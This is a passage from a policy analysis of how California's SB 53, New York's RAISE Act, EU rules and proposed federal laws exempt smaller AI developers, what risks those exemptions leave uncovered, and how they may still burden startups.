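Temporary relief can also become permanent. Regulators originally required small public companies to comply with section 404 from April 2005, but repeatedly postponed the date. Managers' assessments eventually became mandatory, but Congress exempted these companies from the auditor's check in 2010, before it had applied to them. A legislator who wants smaller AI developers to comply eventually should put the deadline in the statute, where an agency cannot move it.

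It also matters how far a company must shrink to become exempt again. Until December 2005, a company that had passed the $75 million threshold could return to the exempt group only if its float and revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. This gap meant that a company could not escape the rule by shrinking slightly. SB 53 has no such gap, so a developer whose revenue slips from $510 million to $490 million is freed from the heavier duties the following January. California could keep a developer in the category until its revenue fell below, say, $300 million.

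The preamble to the EU's AI Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies, including startups, to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. EU law generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. A laboratory with 200 employees and no sales could therefore qualify, depending on who owned it, even if it spent $2 billion a year on computing. For a developer like that, simplification would have to reduce the paperwork without reducing the testing.

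Simplifying the reporting requirements could save most startups nearly as much as exempting them. A regulator could publish a standard form, accept a report already filed in another jurisdiction, and let a developer answer some questions by attaching its system card. If these changes cut the yearly cost of compliance from $2 million to $200,000, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance instead of 20%.

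## What dangers does the exemption leave uncovered?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He contrasted regulating models by their cost and computation with judging their actual risks. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, while ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

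Newsom's veto message does not name any small model that was already dangerous. Its argument is also incomplete, because a law that misses some dangers can still be worth having. The false sense of security does harm only if people stop looking for other dangers once the law is in place, and he offered no evidence that they would.

### Why SB 53 kept a size rule

A year later Newsom signed a law that kept the same compute threshold and added a revenue threshold. The exemption was deliberate. Senator Wiener's office said the bill covered only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development", in a statement reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, but only within that group. He would have had to ask the legislature to extend the law to anyone else.

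Legislators narrowed the bill further in response to industry opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped models below the compute threshold. They kept a lighter tier so that every developer of a frontier model would still have some duties.

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, then used Newsom's argument against the narrower bill. They wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and potentially risky model. They overlooked the lighter tier, but they were right that the heavier duties depend on a company's sales.

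Newsom's objection applies to SB 53 at least as well as to the bill he vetoed. The main difference is that SB 53 requires only disclosure, so the public has less reason to assume that the state has made AI safe.

Four kinds of developer can fall outside the full duties and still build something dangerous.

| Developer | What misses it | Do SB 53's lighter duties help? | Would an R&D-spending test? | Would a capability test? |
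|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory with no revenue | Revenue threshold | A little, if it has passed 10^26 | Yes, if revenue is not also required | Only if it covers unreleased models |
| Maker of a specialised biological model | Compute threshold and the definition of a foundation model | No | No | Yes, if designed for biology |
| Foreign developer of open-weight models | Usually the compute threshold | Only above 10^26, and they are hard to enforce | On paper | It would identify the model but not control the developer |
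| Follower that matches the leaders later | Compute threshold | No | Only for big spenders | Yes, but it could also cover startups |

### Laboratories without revenue

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the usual example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others in June 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 SSI was raising money at a valuation of more than $30 billion and had no revenue. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

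SSI still had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The article cites press reports that Nvidia was investing $5 billion and an estimate that SSI had already raised $7 billion. LinkedIn showed 33 people working there. At SB 1047's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $7 billion would pay for 70 training runs at the compute threshold.

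Outsiders don't know whether Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has done even one training run large enough to bring it under SB 53. If it hasn't, the law places no duties on it, and if it has, SSI has only the lighter duties that apply to smaller developers. While it kept its models to itself, it would not have to publish a transparency report or send the state summaries of risks from internal use, even though most of the risk from a company with no product comes from internal use.

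Nvidia's investment probably does not change this. SB 53 would add Nvidia's revenue to SSI's if Nvidia controlled SSI, but $5 billion would buy only about a seventh of SSI at its 2025 valuation.

After the Nvidia deal, SSI could plausibly meet both the compute test and the R&D-spending test in Anthropic's June 2026 framework. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave it in the lightest tier until it had enough revenue. A capability test would help only if it applied to unreleased models.

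The gap could close without any change in the law if SSI's sales grow enough. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a first product might be close. But even with very strong sales in 2027, SSI would not be subject to California's full duties until 2028.

### Specialised biological and chemical models

The committee's analysis includes the best evidence for Newsom's warning about specialised models. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including some new molecules that might be deadlier than known agents.

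Biological models can also be powerful at a small fraction of California's compute threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025 for anyone to download, is trained on DNA and can write new genetic sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a forty-fifth of the threshold. That much computing would cost about $2.2 million at SB 1047's price. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to make misuse harder. No state transparency law required them to do this or to disclose it.

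SB 53 would probably miss such a model even without a compute threshold. The act's text, reproduced by AGORA, says a frontier model must be a foundation model, one that its developer trained on broad data and designed for "generality of output". A lawyer could argue that a model of all known kinds of DNA is general enough, but a drug-design system is not.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, alongside the general threshold of 10^26 that California later adopted. Training Evo 2 took more than 20 times the lower number. But 10^23 operations cost about $100,000 at the same price, so many university laboratories could cross that threshold. A test based on R&D spending would exempt nearly all of those laboratories. A capability test could single out the few models that help design something dangerous, but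 legislators would also have to drop the requirement that a model be general-purpose.

The 2022 experiment produced a list of molecules, but making any of them would still have taken materials and skill. Specialised models mostly help people who already have that skill, while general chatbots may do more for everyone else. The committee also describes an MIT classroom exercise in which students tested how far chatbots could help people without specialist training. Within an hour, the students had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens.

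A general model that can operate a specialised one could combine the two dangers, and SB 53 covers part of that risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model used with other software only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute". A large developer therefore has reason to assess what its model could do with a tool like Evo 2. When people use the tool directly, screening DNA orders may work better than disclosure. The researchers who ran the MIT exercise recommended strict screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would apply regardless of which model designed the sequence.

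### Foreign developers and open-weight models

The same committee analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but R1 almost certainly falls outside the bill's definition. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a thirtieth of the threshold, and R1's further training would not have made up the difference. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, took an estimated 3 × 10^24 operations. Later models from DeepSeek and Moonshot may have used more.

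If one of these companies passes 10^26 operations, posting the weights online counts as deploying the model, so California would require the company to provide at least the basic transparency report and any incident reports.

Only large developers face civil penalties, and California could struggle to collect them from a company with no staff or assets in the state. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the act, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Those are limited resources for pursuing a company in Hangzhou. California has more leverage over a company such as Alibaba because it does business in the United States.

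CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers. An American cloud company can therefore offer a Chinese model to its customers without publishing anything about the model's risks. Legislators could require cloud companies to test each powerful model they offer and publish the results, but this would not affect people who download the weights and run them on their own machines.

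An R&D-spending test would be hard to apply because California could not easily check a Chinese company's accounts. The capability of an open-weight model is much easier to check, because anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's permission. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and published the results. A state that wants to know how dangerous these models are could pay for similar tests, which would give it better information than a reluctant developer's report.

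### Developers who catch up later

More efficient training also lets followers match leaders' models while staying below the compute threshold. If a leader trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations after about seven months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this would take 12 months.

SB 53's lighter duties leave the same dangers uncovered because they start at the same threshold. The act encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models. It does not extend that encouragement to companies that have never trained a frontier model. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

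Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would keep the imagined follower covered for 23 months at the sixfold rate and about three years at the threefold rate. An R&D-spending test would cover only followers with large budgets, but companies are drawn to following because it is cheap. A capability test would close the gap but could also cover startups. The EU's power to designate individual models avoids covering every startup, but it depends on officials noticing the right model in time.

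### Do the defenders have an answer?

Defenders of the exemption reply that the most capable models appear first at a few large companies. If those companies have to disclose what they find, the government learns of a new danger before anyone else can reproduce it.

How much that helps depends on how long other developers take to catch up. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) still described models that "keep landing uncomfortably close to the American frontier".

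Three or four months is little warning under SB 53, because companies send the state summaries of their internal risks only once a quarter. If a company discovered a dangerous capability just after sending one, officials might not read about it until an open-weight model was about to match it. Changing the law in response would probably take even longer.

These lags probably understate the real lead because they are measured from the leader's public release, and companies sometimes hold a model back. CSIS notes that Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws, in April 2026. The estimates are also based on general tests, and a follower that does well on those may be further behind in biology or hacking.

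The warning is also more useful for some dangers than for others. Software companies can fix many flaws in three months if they know where to look, but nobody can prepare for a new pathogen that quickly. And a large company's safeguards on its own model don't restrain a follower's open-weight model, whose users can remove whatever safeguards it came with.

Other laws still apply to exempt developers, but most of them take effect after someone has done harm. Building a biological weapon and breaking into a computer are crimes whoever trained the model, and people can sue a careless developer of any size. Newsom mentioned in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. But a lawsuit is a weak deterrent to a small company whose model could cause $1 billion in damage, because a company with $10 million can lose no more than that.

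Defenders of the exemption can also argue that disclosure rules do little against a small actor who ignores them. This argument is persuasive for a criminal group and largely persuasive for a foreign laboratory beyond the state's reach. It is much weaker for SSI or the Arc Institute, which have offices in California, reputations to protect and employees who could report a violation. A laboratory that has raised $7 billion can also afford to write a safety framework, so exempting it is the hardest of the four gaps to justify and the simplest to fix.

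### The voluntary federal review

In the summer of 2026, the federal government set up a separate, voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The White House had briefly considered a mandatory review after the restricted release of Mythos, according to CSIS. President Trump signed an executive order in June, and on 4 August officials showed companies how the voluntary review would work.

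The White House did not plan to publish the text, so outsiders know about it mainly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the meetings. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. A participating company gives the government its model for 30 days before release. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.

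The reported definition has no revenue test, so a laboratory like SSI could take part if it had a strong enough model and chose to. The arrangement does less to close the other gaps. Sources told Axios that it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It also excludes open models, and the text reportedly says that nothing in it restricts them after release.

Some open-weight companies criticized that exclusion because they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", Fortune reported. Other critics thought it would help China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according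 to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Under a voluntary review, DeepSeek or Moonshot would still have to agree to give the US government an unreleased model.

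## Do rules for the largest developers still burden firms that are exempt?

California's SB 53 could still burden a startup that has no duties under it. The developer whose model the startup uses might raise prices, a customer might ask the startup for a safety framework, or a company might decide not to publish an open-weight model that the startup hoped to build on. Investors and free-market think tanks argue that such effects make a narrow rule much broader in practice. There is little evidence so far for most of these effects, partly because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

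### The critics' case

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills raise compliance costs "even for small developers with no ties to those states". Companies increasingly build AI products on other companies' models, so a law that covers a base model affects firms far from the state that passed it. They add that a startup "has the fewest options to avoid these burdens", because it cannot easily keep its product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers.

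Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly warned a House subcommittee that when one or two large states regulate, "firms nationally will be forced to comply with the most aggressive regulatory baseline" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). He and a16z both quote the writer Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful".

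The strongest version of this argument assumes that the exemptions work as written. A handful of developers supply the models that thousands of startups use, so startups with nothing to file would still bear some of the cost of regulating those developers, much as shops bear some of the cost of regulating power stations through their electricity bills.

Some critics have overstated how many developers the laws cover. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the state proposals of the time would force every open-source developer to comply, wherever it was based. One of their main examples was New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature had passed. That version had a $100 million cost test that most open-source developers would never have met, and the final text exempts even more of them.

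### Contract terms and questionnaires

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS notes, while SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers and auditors. Any paperwork for a large developer's customers and suppliers would therefore have to come through their contracts with it. The developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased model weights, so it may require a small testing firm that handles them to undergo security checks. The developer also has only 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so it may want customers to tell it promptly about serious misuse.

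Rules for the largest developers might burden exempt suppliers through questionnaires from large companies, but this is still conjecture. In a hypothetical case, a supplier that received ten questionnaires a year and spent 40 hours on each would use about a fifth of one employee's working time. Large companies already sent security questionnaires before any state regulated frontier AI, so it would be hard to tell which questions SB 53 had added.

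Audits of large developers could expose information about the startups that are their customers. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the auditing and data-sharing rules in a June 2026 federal draft "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records" (quoted in Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Under that draft, auditors would have seen developers' unredacted material, which might include information about these customers. But developers could have set security protocols and limited access to protect trade secrets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

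### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

Critics often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, compared with less than 5% for large companies. But the GDPR applies to small companies directly, so most of that loss is probably not a spillover from rules for larger ones. The figure supports exempting startups more than it supports the claim that exemptions fail to protect them.

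A closer parallel is *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites cut their use of these suppliers for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers.

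Here the burden passed from one company to another because a website could be held responsible for what its suppliers did with visitors' data. SB 53 does not make a large developer responsible for its suppliers in this way, or make a business responsible for the developer whose model it uses, so any similar effect should be weaker.

### Firms that modify another company's model

A law can also impose duties directly on firms that modify other companies' models. Appenzeller and Perault describe an image generator that combines OpenAI's CLIP, which interprets images, with a second model that turns noise into a picture. If a law added up the training costs of both models, a small company could exceed a threshold mostly because of money that others had spent. The company might not be able to find out how much they had spent.

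The American state laws largely avoid this problem because they count only the computing a company does itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the model's original training compute generally becomes a provider itself. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it might add its new training data to the existing documentation. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

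The table shows how much training would make a company a new provider, using SB 1047's price of $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Compute used to train the original | One third of it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 (estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2) | 10^24 | $1 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | $6.7 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | $67 million |

A startup that builds on a small model therefore reaches the limit for becoming a provider sooner than one that builds on a large model. A startup that spent just over $1 million on further training of Kimi K2 would become a provider in the EU, but it would not take on the systemic-risk duties, which by default apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Modifying a model above that threshold would bring those duties only if the startup spent at least $3.3 million.

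The guidelines also address Appenzeller and Perault's concern about missing information. A company that cannot learn or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed limit instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if that model posed systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it did not. The second limit is only about $33,000 of training, so secrecy about a model's compute can burden the people who build on it.

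This possible burden is the best documented, but it affects few startups because light fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. It could also arise in the United States if legislators closed the loophole that exempts heavy fine-tuning from SB 53.

### Fewer open-weight models

Perault and Ramaswamy say open-source developers face a "no-win situation". A developer that publishes its weights cannot control where people use them, and people could easily get around a ban on using the model in New York. If New York held the developer responsible anyway, the developer might not publish the weights at all, which would hurt startups that rely on free models.

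SB 53 gives developers little reason to withhold model weights. A covered developer has to publish a report when it releases the weights, but does not have to track or recall copies. A shutdown requirement would be much harder to meet, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people run on their own machines. SB 1047 included one, and the recommendations that Governor Newsom received in November 2026 would let California order emergency shutdowns.

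There is a precedent in Europe, where Meta in 2024 withheld open-weight Llama models that could process images from EU companies and residents, citing unpredictable regulation. European startups lost the right to build on these models, although no regulator had singled out the startups. But that dispute mainly concerned personal data in training, so it is weak evidence about the effects of disclosure rules for catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether SB 53 has stopped or delayed any open-weight release. Continued releases by Chinese companies do not settle the question, because most of their models probably fall outside the act.

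### Higher prices and slower access

Disclosure rules probably have a tiny effect on prices. If compliance cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would be about 0.025% of its annualised revenue in November 2026. If Anthropic passed on the full amount, a startup that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay roughly $250 more.

Losing access to a model could cost a startup much more. On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked people without US citizenship from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Mowshowitz, who supports strong powers to stop dangerous models, wrote that this improvised action had done lasting damage to the reliability of American technology. The directive was not issued under a transparency law, but it shows how quickly an order aimed at one developer can affect its customers. The FRONTIER Act's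 emergency powers would expose startups to the same risk, while a law that requires only disclosure would not.

### Standards that spread without a law

Investors and business customers could also come to expect safety frameworks from all developers, including exempt ones. Some smaller companies have already followed the leaders in publishing them. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks included Cohere and Magic, an AI coding startup, alongside Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But those companies published their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not cause them to do so.

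Thierer prefers voluntary standards to state laws, and praises the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a flexible baseline. If a startup's biggest customer insists on a standard, it may matter little to the startup whether the standard is voluntary or required by law. But a widely accepted document could save the startup from answering a different questionnaire for each customer. The claim that buyers or investors now demand SB 53-style frameworks from exempt startups is also conjecture.

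### The charge of regulatory capture

Perault and Ramaswamy worry that state AI laws could protect large local companies from competitors elsewhere. This concern does not fit SB 53 well, because four of the five companies probably subject to its full duties (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) have their headquarters in California, while a startup in Texas does not have to comply.

The argument that such rules reflect regulatory capture is more plausible when applied to companies that have just outgrown the exemption. A $20 million annual cost would be 3.3% of revenue for a developer with $600 million in sales, about 135 times the share it would be for Anthropic. A leading laboratory could gain an advantage over them from such a rule even though the rule exempts every small startup.

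Safety advocates make nearly the opposite accusation. Hashim thought the federal bill Anthropic had drafted, which leaked in October 2026, was too weak, and wrote that it reads like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised the draft for letting evaluators work without a licence. He expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

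The accusations that a rule costs Anthropic almost nothing and that it holds back rivals are hard to combine. A rival with hundreds of millions in revenue could probably afford to comply with such a rule, and one expensive enough to hold that rival back would usually cost Anthropic something too. The exception is a rule that requires work Anthropic already does and a newcomer would have to start from scratch. Anthropic's 2025 proposal partly fits that description, since the company acknowledged that it would not have to change much. Its June 2026 framework fits less well because it adds outside evaluation and fines linked to worldwide revenue.

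The exemption is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that these laws protect incumbents. The rules Anthropic proposed would bind Anthropic and exempt nearly all of its smaller rivals. The large developers have not acted together either. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and was slow to back SB 53, which would be odd if these laws mainly protected incumbents.

Anthropic's response to a higher size threshold would help distinguish the two readings. If the company only wants to cover giants, it should readily accept a threshold of, say, $5 billion in annual AI revenue, whereas a company that wanted to burden its nearest challengers would resist. Other useful evidence would be whether each laboratory asks for the same things in private as in public, and whether it supports duties that would require it to change its own behaviour. Market data will not settle the question soon, because five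 covered companies are too few for a reliable comparison.

### Which firms pay for conflicting state laws?

Supporters of federal preemption often cite the cost of complying with many different state laws. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country in September 2025, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. When the sponsors released their first federal draft, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the United States fall behind China (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

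Very few of those bills concern frontier models. The three states that have passed frontier laws use nearly identical thresholds, so a startup that is exempt in one is exempt in all three. It pays nothing to comply with these laws, and it would still pay nothing if all fifty states passed laws with the same exemption. It would only need to check occasionally that no state had changed the exemption.

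The few large developers therefore bear the cost of differences between the frontier laws. They can reduce it by following the strictest version of each rule. For example, a company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. It still has to file reports with three agencies, register in two states and pay for an audit in Illinois, but these requirements don't conflict.

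Thierer's two complaints are also in tension. If companies follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, they have to meet one demanding standard rather than fifty conflicting ones. He could reply that the strictest state may change from year to year, which would make planning difficult.

Startups would have more reason to worry if one state dropped the exemption that the others share. If California's AB 1 lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations but kept the existing tiers, a startup that had trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have some duties in California and none in New York or Illinois. Because a startup usually sells the same product nationwide, it would in effect be exempt only if every state exempted it.

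Other AI laws can already affect small firms differently from state to state. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and it has no exemption for small companies. Perault and Ramaswamy also criticise AB 1018, a California proposal that would require developers to test for discriminatory effects, submit to outside audits and name an employee to oversee compliance. Replacing the frontier laws with a federal one would not remove any of these burdens. The patchwork argument for startups is therefore stronger when applied to these other laws than to the frontier laws.

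### a16z's constitutional argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this doctrine the dormant Commerce Clause. Perault and Ramaswamy identify three limits on states:

1. They may not favour local businesses over outsiders, which few AI bills do.
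2. They may not impose burdens on interstate commerce that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Lawyers call this Pike balancing, after a 1970 case.
3. They may not control business that takes place entirely outside their borders.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that state rules on developing AI models may break the second and third limits. For example, a company in Seattle might have to publish its safety policies because someone else used its model in New York, even though it wrote those policies and trained the model outside New York. They accept that states can punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, within their borders.

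The most relevant precedent is the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. The Court noted that farmers could change all their farms to comply, set some aside for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer has no comparable choice, since it cannot easily make a separate model for one state or control where other people deploy the one it has.

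That reply made more sense for the bills they were discussing than for SB 53, because an exempt startup has no disclosure duty to avoid. The companies with the full duties can absorb the cost or pass it on. Even the four justices who would have struck down the pork law pointed to a price increase of 9.2% and costs of $290 million to $348 million. If five AI companies each spent $20 million a year on compliance, the total would be $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI alone have annualised revenue of about $150 billion.

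The argument about out-of-state conduct is harder to dismiss. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales outside the state. Some commentators think the Supreme Court no longer treats the limit on controlling out-of-state conduct as a separate rule, so courts may disagree. New York's law covers only models with some link to the state, but Perault and Ramaswamy object that another company can bring a model there without the developer's involvement. They also cite recent appeals court rulings that similar disclosure rules for social media violated free speech. Companies could use those rulings in a separate challenge to a transparency law.

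No court has yet resolved the issue for frontier AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law on AI discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement arguing that existing federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

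### Federal law in place of state law

Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so the state laws are still in force or scheduled to take effect. The main federal proposals differ widely in how they would treat those laws.

| Measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's clause on federal rules | Developers may follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports | In force, but there is no federal frontier law to use |
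| Great American AI Act, June draft | Suspends state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Bars state duties on developers in three areas | Referred to two House committees |
| Representative Trahan's November revision | Displaces weaker state laws and keeps stronger ones | Proposed |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Displaces some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Anthropic has promised to rewrite this part |

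SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and meeting that standard counts as complying with California's. This option does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports, which a large developer would still have to publish under state law. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so developers do not face different local rules within California.

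The June draft of the Great American AI Act went much further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have stopped states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model". States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI. But many laws cover both development and use, so courts might have struggled to classify some of them, such as a chatbot law that required changes in training.

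This draft would have eased some rules for exempt startups. Mollenkamp reports that it would have displaced AB 2013, the training-data law, and part of a California law on watermarks for AI-generated content. It would also have limited federal duties to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a smaller frontier developer would have lost its lighter California duties without taking on any federal ones for at least three years.

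Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" and said the draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling. The sponsors then narrowed the preemption. Representative Lori Trahan's office says the July bill preempts state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and leaves states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The office also says the advocacy group Public Knowledge now supports the bill because of this change.

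Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill would override new state laws, but the sponsors' summary also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace. This could lead to court disputes over what "new" means. The July bill also did not provide for preemption to end if the federal duties were struck down. If a court struck them down on free-speech grounds, states might be unable to replace them.

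In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the bill's preemption and to its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to its committees on energy and commerce and on science.

Trahan's 19 November summary calls for "floor preemption", under which states could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a law is "more protective", which also matters for startups. The July version would probably stop a state from extending catastrophic-risk disclosure to small developers that Congress had exempted. Under a floor, a state could argue that covering more developers makes its law more protective, and the federal exemption would no longer protect startups nationwide. Democrats take control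 of the House in January 2027, which improves a floor's prospects there.

In June 2026, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless the federal law is "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also wanted this preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to legislate on matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

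Many critics thought the leaked draft did not meet that condition. Stanciuc reports that it would displace some state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. A federal system in which evaluators certify themselves could therefore replace Illinois's audit requirement. The Commerce Department would also need a federal court's approval to block a model. Anthropic's June framework had included a court-based option, so this was one of the company's own proposals, though a weaker one.

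In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, with ambiguities resolved in the states' favour. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz called the reply an improvement but still unacceptable, because he did not consider the draft a "very strong federal standard".
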